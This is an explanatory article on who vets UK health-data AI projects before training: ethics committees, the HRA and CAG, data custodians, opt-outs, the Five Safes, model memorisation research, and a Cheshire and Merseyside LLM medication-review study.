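# Who vets health-data AI research before a model is trained: ethics bodies, data custodians, regulators and audits of purpose

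## What does it mean to vet a health-data AI project before training?

Hospitals and general practices in the UK hold records on almost everyone who lives there, and researchers use those records to train artificial intelligence (AI) models that predict illness or the need for care. Ethics committees, the organisations that hold the records, and regulators each examine part of such a project, at different times and with different powers. No single body decides whether it may go ahead.

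Take a university team that wants to predict which patients will have an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months, so that GPs can offer them help earlier. The team needs both hospital and GP records. Before any training starts, someone has to settle:

- what exactly the model will predict: any emergency admission, or only those that earlier care could have prevented
- whose records go in, how many years of them, and whether doctors' free-text notes go in too
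- whether the team sees names and NHS numbers and, if not, who removes them
- on what legal ground the team may use records of patients who never agreed to it
- where the training happens, and whether the finished model may leave that place
- who will act on the predictions, and how

### Three questions under one word

"Approved" is a slippery word for a project like this, because an approval may answer any of three separate questions.

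One question in vetting a project is whether its purpose is acceptable. The research purpose is the question, intended use and expected benefit that a researcher states when asking to use patient data. Most patients would probably support a model that helps GPs reach frail people before a crisis. An insurer might want the same model, with identical data and code, to set premiums.

A worthy aim does not by itself make the team's use of the data lawful. The records exist because patients went to see a doctor, and the law restricts what anyone else may do with them.

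The third question is whether the planned model fits the research purpose. Suppose the team trains the model on past admissions. These reflect illness, but also how many beds the hospital had, how far away the patient lived and whether the patient could get a GP appointment. The model could predict admissions very well and still give a low score to a sick person who tends not to reach hospital, which is roughly the person the GPs hoped to find. We call a check for this kind of mismatch a purpose audit. Before training, someone compares the model's data, prediction target and planned use with the research purpose. It is less clear who is responsible for this question than for the other two.

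### What a trained model keeps

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until its predictions match past examples. With patient records, the examples are usually timelines of events: a diagnosis, a prescription, a gap of three months, a blood test, an admission. The model predicts what comes next from the earlier part of a timeline. The training program compares the prediction with what happened, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this across many thousands of patients.

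Ideally, a trained model captures only patterns that hold across many people, but sometimes it also retains details of one person's record, which researchers call memorisation. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not flag it in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had the disease in the training data.

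The line is hard to draw in practice. When Tonekaboni and colleagues gave a records model only a patient's demographic details, its predictions of sensitive diagnoses were close to random. They improved markedly when the model also had the first 50 codes of the patient's record. Some of these predictions were medically sound, such as HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell. But the model also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its runs for a 48-year-old when it had little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit to go on. The researchers marked such cases for further testing.

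Other results range from alarming to fairly mild. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained existing language models, the kind behind chatbots, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the US legal category for identifying medical details. The researchers also checked 200 outputs by hand and found another 98 cases of potentially sensitive material, such as diagnoses and family relationships.

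In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found much less memorisation in a model of coded events from electronic health records (EHRs). They trained it on 228,508 patients from a US hospital dataset and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's timeline. Because the labels were random, a model could recover them better than chance only by memorising them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, recovery reached 0.549 for patients in the training data and stayed at about 0.5 for everyone else. A second model, which they deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients, recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorisation. None of their attacks reliably extracted an individual's details.

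That is only partly reassuring, because the model was tiny by current standards, with 49.5 million parameters, and Li and colleagues found that memorisation grows with model size. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause. Still, a team decides before training how large the model will be and whether it will use coded events or free text.

A hospital can delete a person's row from a database in seconds, but removing that person's data from a trained model is much harder because the model has no such row. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) treats retraining without the person's data as the gold standard, though one that is often too expensive or practically impossible. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, which start from the trained model and the records to forget and try to reach the model that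 retraining would have produced.

A toy model that stores only the longest stay on a hospital ward shows why unlearning can fail in principle. It stores 30 for a ward with stays of 3, 7 and 30 days, and also for a ward with stays of 3, 12 and 30 days. If the 30-day patient is removed, the correct answer is 7 for the first ward and 12 for the second, but nobody can work out which from the stored number. The paper's own example is the support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, which also discards information that unlearning would need. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood. So the time before training is the last point at which leaving someone out takes almost no effort.

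### De-identified data may still be personal data

Research teams often respond to such worries by pointing out that the records carry no names. De-identified data are records stripped of names and other direct identifiers, but a person may still be recognisable from them. Data are anonymous only if the chance of identifying anyone is sufficiently remote.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses two main indicators to assess anonymisation in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance it is reviewing after a 2025 change in the law. Singling out means isolating one person's record from the rest, and linkability means joining that record to other information about the same person. The ICO illustrates singling out with a table of six early COVID-19 patients that gives only age band, hospital area and condition. One patient is in their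 twenties. Young patients were rare at the time, so someone might be able to identify this one from newspaper reports. The emergency-admissions team wants years of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits for each patient, and few people have the same sequence of these as anyone else.

Whether a file counts as personal data also depends on who holds it. A hospital may replace NHS numbers with codes and keep the key that links the two, a technique called pseudonymisation. The file remains personal data for the hospital. It may be anonymous for an outside recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, but not for a contractor working on the hospital's behalf, because the test is then whether the hospital can identify anyone.

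This distinction has already caused a dispute. The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the "de-identified" records of about 57 million people used to train the Foresight model remained personal data. The group also objects that large models embed patient data "in a way no one can check". That goes too far, since Stibbe and colleagues did check, but their clearest test required training a separate model with the labels built in.

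### Two layers of law, and who answers for the data

Two sets of rules apply to patient records in the UK. The first is the common law duty of confidentiality, which judges have developed case by case. Under this duty, what a patient tells a clinician in confidence should not leave the care team without a legal justification. The second is data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which covers every use of personal data. It requires a lawful basis and, for high-risk uses, a written assessment of the risks to individuals, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

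A team has to satisfy both, and the word "consent" is particularly confusing because it means something different in each. According to the Health Research Authority's *Data access and re-identification risk intervention*, giving a developer identifiable records, even just to remove the names, is a disclosure of confidential information and needs the patients' explicit consent or another legal ground. Even a hospital that anonymises its own records needs a lawful basis under data protection law. Where asking patients is impossible or highly impractical, the usual alternative is section 251 support, a permission under the NHS Act 2006 to use confidential patient information without consent.

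Using anonymous data does not exempt a project from research review. According to the Health Research Authority's *Step 5*, researchers need the Authority's approval to use data from NHS organisations even if the data were anonymous before they received them.

The data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. A data processor, such as a software supplier, acts on the controller's instructions. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice is the controller for its own patients' records, and the GP partners decide what to share and on what terms. A team that wants GP records from a whole county may therefore need agreement from dozens of practices, as well as from the hospitals. A data custodian is an organisation that holds patient data and decides who may use them. It is often,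 but not always, the controller.

England may soon change who controls its health data. The Health Bill, which had reached the House of Lords by November 2026 according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), would create a single patient record for each person and abolish NHS England, which runs the health service nationally and is one of the main custodians of its data. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that NHS England did not think it "appropriate" for GPs to be the data controller under the new arrangement. The bill would give researchers no new legal route to the data, because the single record could be used for research only where a separate legal basis already exists, according to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026).

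### The national data opt-out

Since May 2018, patients in England have been able to opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* reports 3,619,104 opt-outs in November 2024, or 5.40% of people registered with a GP. An opt-out stays in force after death.

The national data opt-out covers less than many patients might suppose. NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out* sets out how an organisation determines whether it applies. The organisation first checks whether it wants to use confidential patient information, because the opt-out does not apply to anonymised data. It then identifies how it will meet the duty of confidentiality. A patient who has explicitly agreed to a particular study stays in that study even if they have opted out. If a project relies on section 251 support, the opt-out applies unless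 the project has a specific exemption, according to NHS Digital's *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document*.

Whether an objector's record goes into the emergency-admissions model depends on how the team gets its data. Objectors are normally removed first if the team uses identifiable records under section 251, but they stay in if the data count as anonymised. Much of the dispute over the term "de-identified" comes from this difference. If people who opt out differ in health from those who do not, removing them will probably make the model work slightly less well for people like them. When someone opts out after training, there is also the unlearning problem, because it is hard to remove a record's influence from a trained model.

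### The Five Safes

Many UK custodians weigh requests with a framework called the Five Safes. Operators of secure data environments, the controlled computer systems in which approved researchers analyse data without taking them away, adopted it widely in 2020, as UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework?* recounts. *The Five Safes* puts it as five questions, which come down to these:

- **Safe projects:** is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible?
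- **Safe people:** will the users handle the data properly?
- **Safe data:** could someone identify a patient from the data themselves?
- **Safe settings:** does the system limit unauthorised use and mistakes?
- **Safe outputs:** do the results reveal anything about an individual?

Only the line on projects concerns purpose, and it combines the three earlier questions into one judgement. The line on outputs refers to statistical results. A trained model is hard to check under it, because a checker can read a table of averages but not a file of several million numbers. medConfidential would keep the model inside the secure environment and let only the findings out. That would suit a study of which patients fare badly, but not a team that aims to build a tool for GPs.

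### Who can say no

Research ethics committees (RECs) are independent panels that give an ethical opinion on a study before it starts. The Health Research Authority (HRA) runs the research ethics service in England and approves research in the NHS. The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) advises on the use of identifiable information without consent in England and Wales, and the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) advises on requests for NHS England's data. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including some software.

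A newer organisation, the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), exists to give researchers a simpler route to health data, but the controllers keep their legal duties. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announces £7.2 million for eleven projects.

| Body | Question it asks | When it acts | Refuse or advise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC | Is the study ethical? | Before the study starts | Gives an opinion; where a study needs REC review, an unfavourable one blocks HRA approval |
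| HRA | Does the study meet the ethical, legal and governance standards for NHS research? | Before the study starts | Can refuse |
| CAG | Is there a good enough case for using identifiable information without consent? | Before any such disclosure | Advises; the HRA decides on research applications |
| Data controllers (GP practices, hospital trusts, NHS England) | Should this team have these data, and on what terms? | Before access, then through the agreement | Can refuse |
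| AGD | Should NHS England agree to this request for its data? | Before NHS England decides | Advises |
| ICO | Does the use comply with data protection law? | Before training if a controller consults it about a high risk it cannot reduce; otherwise mostly after a complaint or incident | Does not approve projects; can order an organisation to stop |
| MHRA | Is the product safe, and does it perform as its maker intends? | From clinical testing of a device onwards | Can block a clinical investigation or restrict a product; does not control access to training data |

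## What do research ethics bodies check, and what escapes them?

The university team that wants to predict emergency admissions first needs a sponsor, the organisation that takes overall responsibility for a study. For academic research, this is often the university. The team then applies through IRAS, the online system for UK health research applications. Health Research Authority staff check how the study handles data and whether it complies with the law. A research ethics committee reviews the ethics if the study falls within its remit. If anyone outside the care team will see identifiable records without consent, the application also goes to the Confidentiality Advisory Group.

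### What the HRA asks about data

The Health Research Authority's *5.1 Assessment of Information Governance, Data Protection Compliance and Data Security* (2025) lists the questions its reviewers ask. The sponsor must explain which personal data each NHS organisation will collect and pass on, on what lawful basis, and when the data stop being personal. Reviewers also check what would prevent re-identification and whether any data leave NHS systems or the UK. One national review of these points saves each hospital from doing its own.

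The only mention of AI in the list of key considerations is that the sponsor should tell participants whether AI or machine learning systems will use their data. That works well enough when a study recruits people, but patients in a study of old records don't receive an information sheet, so the notice will probably be a web page that few of them ever see.

These questions mostly concern lawfulness and security, so a team could answer all of them well and still train its model to predict the wrong thing.

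### What an ethics committee weighs

Research ethics committees ought to discuss a study's purpose, and to some extent they do. The current rules are in the Health Research Authority's *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which replaced the Governance Arrangements for Research Ethics Committees on 28 April 2026. Members are unpaid volunteers drawn from health professionals, researchers, and lay people with no professional involvement in research. Each committee holds ten full meetings a year and needs at least five members present, including the chair and one lay member. It has 30 days from a valid application to give an initial outcome, and another 10 days after receiving any further information it requests. A sub-committee can deal with studies that raise no material ethical issues.

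Members examine the study's rationale and aims, and weigh the expected benefits to participants and others against the risks and inconvenience. They look at how the researchers will obtain consent and protect people's interests. They also ask whether the study excludes anyone without good reason, so they can ask who is missing from the admissions team's records. Their opinion may be favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable.

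The committee accepts what applicants tell it without investigating whether it is true. It also does not reassess the quality of the science. Assessing that is the sponsor's job, and the committee relies on an assurance that suitable experts have reviewed the study.

Choosing what a model predicts involves both statistical and moral judgement, for example about whether past admissions are a fair stand-in for a patient's need for care. An ethics committee member may see this choice as a technical detail that peer reviewers have already settled. A peer reviewer may check that the model can predict admissions but never ask what GPs will do for a sick patient with a low score.

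An ethics committee may consider anything relevant to the balance of benefit and risk, and it may consult a specialist referee, who advises but takes no part in the decision. A committee with a member or referee who has the right expertise could therefore do much of a purpose audit, though the rules do not require it to.

This restraint is defensible. According to the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), UK committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. Volunteers could not redo the scientific review of that many projects, and many of them would do it worse than the original reviewers. They also leave safety to the MHRA in research it regulates. This division of labour works only if someone on the scientific side checks the target. In the admissions project, that is the responsibility of the sponsor,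 which is also the team's employer and presumably wants the study to go ahead.

### After the favourable opinion

A committee does not supervise the research it has approved. It may ask for progress reports, and it may reconsider its opinion when it receives new information. If that information would have led it to refuse the study at the start, it notifies the authority that enforces the relevant law. Where the law names no such authority, the Health Research Authority expects the committee to tell the sponsor and the chief investigator that its opinion is no longer favourable.

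Researchers have to report certain changes. *An update from our simplified arrangements for consent advisory group* lists the categories in use since 28 April 2026: substantial modifications, modifications of an important detail, and minor modifications. Suppose the admissions team planned to predict only preventable admissions, found too few of them to train on, and switched to all admissions. A committee would probably want to know, because the model now serves a somewhat different purpose. But the committee will find out only if the team recognises the switch as more than a technical adjustment.

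### The section 251 route

According to the Health Research Authority, confidential patient information is information about a person's health or care that was obtained under a duty of confidence and from which the person can be identified. Records without names still count if the person could be identified using other information that the holder has or is likely to get.

In England and Wales, Section 251 support lets people outside the care team see such information without consent. In Scotland, applicants go to the Public Benefit and Privacy Panel. The NHS Act 2006 sets the main tests for Section 251 support. The use must have a medical purpose and serve better patient care or the wider public interest. It must also be necessary, meaning the team has no other reasonably practicable way to get the same result, given the cost and available technology. The admissions team would have to explain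 why it cannot ask patients for consent or work with anonymous data. The CAG also expects applicants to have discussed the plan with people like those whose records they want.

The process usually runs as follows:

1. The team submits its application. Once HRA staff have validated it, the team receives an invitation to an online CAG meeting. The Health Research Authority now expects applicants to attend, as the Goldacre review of health data had recommended.
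2. The CAG discusses the case and often gives a provisional outcome with a list of questions. The Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group meetings and minutes* (2025) lists 18 full meetings that year.
3. A smaller sub-committee considers the team's answers, often by correspondence.
4. The CAG sends its advice to the HRA, which takes the decision on research. For other uses, such as clinical audit, the decision belongs to the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care.
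5. If support follows, it comes with conditions, and the team reports back at an annual review.

By law, research that relies on section 251 also needs a favourable opinion from an ethics committee.

### A records study before the CAG

The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2025) describe a Cardiff University study of whether geography, gender, language or income affects who takes up genetic testing in Wales. The researchers wanted the records of everyone referred to the Welsh genomics service over 30 years, between 50,000 and 100,000 people. This is not an AI project, but an AI team that links records would need much the same arrangements.

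The researchers planned to split these records into two files joined by a study code. The file with names, NHS numbers, dates of birth and postcodes would go to Digital Health and Care Wales, which would replace the identifiers with an anonymous linking code. The other file would go to the SAIL Databank, which holds linked Welsh health records for research and would use the code to match the two. The researchers needed support because preparing the files would require them to open the identifiable records at the genomics service.

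The CAG asked the team to consult lay people and people who had had a genetic test, preferably including some who had tested negative. It also asked for a plain-English information sheet, a single contact point for opting out, and an opt-out period of about two months. The researchers took their redrafted sheet to a Women's Institute meeting and contacted several patient charities.

Three CAG members noticed that the researchers' reply described discussions of the study and the leaflet's readability, but gave no sign that the team had told anyone it would use confidential information without consent. The CAG still recommended support, on condition that the team raised this with patient representatives and reported back at the first annual review.

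Catching that shows what the CAG is good at. All seven points it had raised with the researchers concerned data security or what patients would know and could refuse. An AI team could satisfy the CAG on all seven and still have chosen a bad prediction target.

The CAG can also be quite forgiving. The same minutes record that a team at Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust sought support for a registry of thymic tumours, a group of rare cancers. The trust had not put a notice about the registry on its website, although its own researchers had repeatedly tried to arrange one. The CAG accepted this and asked for an update at the annual review. It also accepted a survey in which 30 of 33 respondents felt very comfortable with the use of their data and none objected. The researchers had recruited respondents through a patient charity's web page and clinic visits, where they were unlikely to find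 many objectors.

### Same model, no ethics committee

Everything so far assumes that someone outside the care team sees identifiable records. If nobody does, the ethics committee may drop out altogether.

The Health Research Authority exempts from review any research that uses only anonymous information. Information counts as anonymous if the people accessing it could not reasonably identify anyone. The exemption applies even if an intermediary anonymised the records just before handing them over, provided the intermediary had a legal basis for doing so. Review is normally required when someone de-identifies confidential records specifically for a study, or moves them outside NHS systems for linkage, unless an exemption applies. The need for review therefore depends largely on whether the resulting file is anonymous or only has the names removed.

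The Health Research Authority considers a coded file unlikely to be personal data for an outside recipient whose contract forbids accessing the key or trying to re-identify anyone.

The admissions team could therefore take two routes. It could collect identifiable hospital and GP records and link them itself, which would require section 251 support and ethics committee review. Or an NHS organisation could link the records on its own systems, replace the identifiers with codes and release the file under contract. If the file counts as anonymous in the university's hands, the team needs no NHS ethics review. It still needs HRA approval, so officials see the project, but no committee has to discuss whether it is a good idea. Both routes use the same patients' records to produce the same model, and GPs could use its scores in the same ways.

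The reasoning behind the exemption is that ethics committees exist mainly to protect research participants, and it is hard to harm people by reading their records if nobody can identify them. The Health Research Authority even states that research on anonymised human tissue "presents no outstanding issues with regards to research ethics".

This seems right for a tissue sample but much less convincing for a predictive model. A patient whose need the model underestimates may miss out on help even if the training data were anonymous or didn't include that patient. Other checks may apply when a health service uses the model and such harm arises, but by then the team has chosen its data and target, trained the model and perhaps spent several years on it.

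Some projects exempt from required ethics review still get one. Under the Health Research Authority's *UK REC Policy Document* (2026), a committee with the capacity may agree to review an exempt study that raises material ethical issues. A university's own ethics committee may also review exempt studies, but neither body has to. According to the same document, a separate arrangement lets UK Health Security Agency researchers use identifiable records with patients' consent after review by the agency's own ethics group.

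### Approving a database once

Committees may also review a new research database before anyone knows exactly which studies will use it. For example, an ethics committee gave the thymic tumour registry a favourable opinion in December 2024. The Confidentiality Advisory Group recommended five years of support, after which the registry must apply for an extension.

External researchers will receive only anonymised data, or coded data that the registry regards as effectively anonymous. They will apply to the registry's own data access committee, which includes lay members and considers scientific merit, ethics and fit with the registry's objectives. A hospital team that later wants to train a survival model on these data will normally go to that committee. It probably won't go to an NHS ethics committee, because of the exemption for anonymous data.

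Having the people who run a database review each project could even be an improvement. Those who run a registry of rare tumours know far better than a general committee which fields are unreliable and which patients tend to be missing. But they built the registry for researchers to use, so they may be inclined to approve requests. The public also gets less assurance than the words "ethically approved database" suggest, since the ethics committee approved the collection and the rules for access, and may never hear of the model.

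### When is building a model "research"?

Ethics committees review research but not service evaluation (assessing how well an existing service is working), clinical audit (comparing a service with a set standard) or public health surveillance. These activities can look exactly like research because they may involve the same records and statistical methods. In the Health Research Authority's *Is my project research?* (2025), Simon Kolstoe, who chairs an ethics committee, says that surveillance involves similar activities to research but has a different purpose.

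The thymic tumour registry shows how labelling a project as research can determine whether an ethics committee must review it. The registry's team filed two applications with the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), one for research and one for managing health services, covering the same patients and data sources. The CAG recommended support for both on nearly identical conditions, but only the research application required a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. The CAG reviewed the non-research use because the registry wanted identifiable records without consent. If the hospital had been evaluating its own service with its own staff, or with anonymous data, neither the CAG nor an ethics committee would have had a reason to review the work.

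AI development fits poorly into the categories of research and non-research. A hospital might build an admissions model to plan its staffing and call the work service improvement. A year later it might publish the results, and a company might then offer to turn the model into a product. The NHS's *Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities* advises teams to consider their underlying intentions, and warns that a service evaluation may later become research and need approvals. The advice is reasonable, but a review at that stage can't influence which records were used to build the model, because it already exists.

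The Health Research Authority (HRA) defends the line between research and service evaluation on practical grounds. Janet Messer, then its director of approvals, argued in an HRA article that service evaluation is a normal part of running healthcare, that care teams are accountable for it, and that sending every evaluation to an ethics committee "would not be a good use of everyone's time". She is surely right about most evaluations. A count of how many patients waited more than four hours, for example, does not need a committee. The case for review is stronger for a model that will rank patients for years, but the definition of service evaluation does not clearly separate such a model from a simple count.

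Even the Health Research Authority (HRA) has said that people need to know more clearly when AI work counts as research. It said this to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises on future rules (*HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). The confusion is not new. The web contractor Studio 24 describes helping the HRA with an earlier decision tool for AI applicants, paid for by the NHSX AI Lab, a former NHS programme.

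### How well do committees handle AI?

The best-known British criticism is the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 report *Looking Before We Leap*. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, looked mainly at university and corporate ethics committees. It concluded that many lacked the expertise, training and resources to assess AI research. It also argued that traditional research ethics focuses on a study's participants, while much of the harm from AI falls on other people later. Its recommendations included training committee members and reviewing high-risk projects at several stages.

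The report is now partly out of date. NHS committees work under new rules that direct them to consider benefits to other individuals and groups, as well as unjustified exclusion from research. The organisations that appoint committees also share information about novel kinds of study. But the Health Research Authority still instructs committees to act primarily in the interests of participants, and its rules on progress reports fall short of the staged review that the institute wanted. The report's findings about university committees are also relevant, because those committees may review projects that do not have to go to an NHS committee.

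There is little direct evidence on how well committees review AI research. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, Sidaway, Collett and Kolstoe (2023) collected feedback from 151 current members at three annual training events, asking them to reflect critically on their reviews and suggest new ideas. The questions were about ethics review in general rather than AI in particular. The sample was also limited to members who attended training, and some of the researchers worked for the HRA.

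*Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, published in 2026, concerns AI and draws on interviews with people involved with health research ethics committees in Tanzania. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and used questions adapted from a toolkit for assessing what committees need. Such interviews can reveal where members feel unprepared, but not how often a committee misses a flaw. Tanzanian committees also work in a different system from British ones.

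A more useful study would give several ethics committees the same AI application with a known problem, such as a prediction target that tracks hospital capacity more than illness, and count how many noticed. Without a study like this, neither critics nor defenders of ethics committees can say how often committees approve bad AI proposals.

### The HRA's two-year AI plan

The HRA published its AI plan in May 2026, after three cabinet ministers had asked for one in a joint letter, according to the Health Research Authority's *New two-year plan to support safe use of AI* (2026). The plan runs to 2028 and has three priorities:

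- to make clear when developing, evaluating or introducing AI counts as research
- to clarify when researchers may use AI and other data-driven methods to search health information for people to invite into studies
- to make reviews of AI research well informed, rigorous and consistent

Under the first priority, the Health Research Authority's main task is to produce a new version of "Is my study research?", the online tool that teams use to find out whether they need review. It plans to test the new version with users and run a pilot before the full launch. It also intends to set out, with the MHRA and others, what it expects when researchers use synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones).

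A clearer tool would help honest teams that don't know whether their work needs ethics review, but it would not necessarily send more models to a committee. The plan's stated aim is proportionate regulation, with no unnecessary review of activities that are not research, so a clearer line could just as easily exempt more AI development from review. The measure of success for this work is a 20% cut in the percentage of people who report duplication when setting up a study. That is a reasonable goal, but it measures the burden on researchers and would not show whether a harmful project had been missed.

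The third priority addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism more directly. The HRA will gather feedback from its staff and from REC and CAG members about AI applications, then use it to improve training and to tell applicants what information reviewers need. The plan does not commit the HRA to having AI specialists on every committee or a specific check of a model's prediction target.

The plan had few reported results by November 2026, though it was only six months old. The Health Research Authority's *News and updates* (2026) lists no new decision tool among its announcements from 15 September to 24 November. The HRA announced an AI study with the University of Bristol on 16 November, and in October it responded to an ICO consultation on anonymisation and pseudonymisation. That consultation may affect more projects than the new tool, because the exemption from ethics review depends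 on what counts as anonymous. A stricter interpretation would return some research on coded patient records to committee review, while a looser one would exempt more of it.

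## How do data custodians judge a research purpose?

Research on coded records that count as anonymous can go ahead without review by an NHS ethics committee, so often only the data custodian judges whether the research is a good use of those records.

The admissions team would deal with at least two custodians. NHS England holds national hospital records, and GP practices, or a regional environment on their behalf, hold the rest. All of them will ask what the model is for, but some will examine the answer much more closely than others.

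### Applying to NHS England

NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS)* lists six stages: enquiry, application, approval, access, audit and deletion of the data. Applicants must state which data they want and for what purpose. At the enquiry stage, staff advise them on how to improve the application and whether it is likely to succeed. Some weak proposals are probably dropped at this stage, so a low number of formal refusals would not prove that NHS England approves almost every proposal.

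NHS England can then put the request to the Advisory Group for Data (AGD), which combines independent members with NHS England staff and publishes its minutes. The group can question the purpose, the expected benefits and what patients will know about the project. It also advises on GP data collected for the pandemic, the kind that Foresight used.

The AGD's advice does not bind NHS England, which can approve a request that the group opposes. But NHS England may have to justify overriding published advice, so the group probably has more influence than its formal position suggests. That influence depends on the group receiving the request and on someone outside NHS England reading the minutes.

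A successful applicant signs a data sharing agreement, a contract that specifies the data, the permitted purpose, who may work on the data and for how long. The custodian can write applicants' statements into this contract and end access if they break it, whereas an ethics committee relies on what applicants tell it.

How much a team can change its project depends heavily on the wording of its agreement. For example, if the agreement lets the team "predict emergency admissions so that GPs can offer earlier help", the team could switch from predicting preventable admissions to predicting all admissions without breaching its contract.

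NHS England also publishes a register of the uses it has agreed to. medConfidential, a frequent critic of official bodies, calls such registers "the canonical reference for data uses" in *The new Health Data Research Service could be good* (2026). It criticises Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute, for keeping a separate list with less information. A register lets outsiders object to a project, but usually only after the custodian has approved it.

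### What counts as a benefit?

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allows NHS England to share data with researchers only for the provision of health or adult social care, or the promotion of health. This excludes an insurer that wants to use an admissions model to set premiums, but companies can still qualify, since a drug company's research may well promote health.

Other custodians apply similar tests. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies GP records for research, requires projects to show a public health benefit, according to CPRD's *Study approval* (2026). Each project also needs a named chief investigator responsible for keeping to CPRD's terms.

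The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on confidential health information, issued guidance in 2022 on how to judge public benefit. Under this guidance, a benefit may be indirect or take years to arrive, and it may go to a small group, such as people with a rare disease. A company may profit from the work, but profit cannot be its only purpose. Custodians should weigh the benefits against the risks, including risks to particular groups.

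The expected benefit of a predictive model depends on several steps. The admissions model must find the right patients, their GPs must have appointments to offer, and the appointments must prevent some of the admissions. A custodian could ask for evidence on each step. If local GPs have no spare appointments, nobody will call most of the patients identified, however good the model is.

Still, a custodian can apply the public benefit test carefully without ever comparing the prediction target with the records, because "fewer emergency admissions" sounds like a benefit whichever target the research team picks.

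### What a local group approved in Cheshire and Merseyside

A regional decision from 2025 shows how this works in practice. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could read a patient's record and spot prescribing problems. The lead researchers came from i.AI, the government's AI unit. The team worked in a secure environment holding the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, including GP events, medicines and hospital episodes. They tested existing models and trained none on the records, but training one would raise many of the same questions.

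The local NHS data programme's Data Access and Asset Group approved the study after the researchers completed a data access request form and a data protection impact assessment. It granted access from 8 June to 8 November 2025. The records were pseudonymised, and the researchers did not need each patient's consent. The data controllers in the area received notice of the study and could withdraw their patients. Normand and colleagues name no research ethics committee in their account of data governance and ethical approval.

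These arrangements look fairly strong on privacy. The model and the software a clinician used to check its answers both ran inside the environment, so patient data never left it. The controllers' right to withdraw also gave them real power, although a practice that overlooked the notice stayed in by default.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the main model in the study, in August 2025, about two months after access began. Unless the group considered a later amendment, it approved the study without knowing which model the researchers would mainly test. That seems acceptable for a test in a sealed environment, but it would be harder to defend for a training project, because a model's size and type affect how much it memorises.

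The researchers also found a problem that neither document was likely to reveal. They had hoped to use the coded records to identify patients with a medication problem. GPs' medication reviews carry codes for whether the reviewer found an issue, but these codes barely indicated whether anyone had acted. Within three months, medicines had changed after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding an issue and 30.2% of those coded as finding none.

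A team that trained a model to predict that code could have reported good accuracy for a nearly useless model. Normand and colleagues instead asked an experienced clinician to judge the cases. After excluding records with poor data, they had 277 patients to analyze. A purpose audit needs checks like their preliminary comparison, but they made it after approval because it required the data.

Other gaps are easier to foresee. The model recommended urgent insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes because her record showed no insulin prescription. She must already have been receiving insulin, and the clinician concluded that a hospital service was prescribing it and that its prescriptions do not appear in the GP record. Custodians are well placed to warn researchers about such gaps because their staff know what the records leave out.

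A custodian might also have asked why the study needed so many people's records. The researchers chose their cases from a test set of 200,000 patients, of whom 8,326 met at least one standard indicator of risky prescribing. Finding enough such patients takes a large pool, but 200,000 was apparently sufficient. There may be a good reason to give the team the other 1.9 million records, and a published decision could have stated it.

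The approval can still be defended, because the study produced results the NHS would want to know before buying such a system. The model flagged every patient in whom the clinician saw a problem, but got all the issues and the remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. The local group's decision allowed the work to go ahead, but the researchers themselves did most of the work of checking whether the data suited the question.

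### Scotland and Wales

In Scotland, the national Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care makes these decisions. Researchers who need NHS Scotland data about individuals must apply to the panel for "information governance scrutiny", according to *PBPP Approval Pathway*. Some projects qualify for a separate route through the *Researcher Access Service*, which uses the same entry point.

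The panel can have more power than the AGD, which can only advise refusing an application. According to *Data Access Approvals*, from the Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee, the panel may represent the data controller for national NHS data, and it can then refuse an application itself. For other NHS data, Caldicott Guardians, the senior staff responsible for protecting patient confidentiality, represent the data controller.

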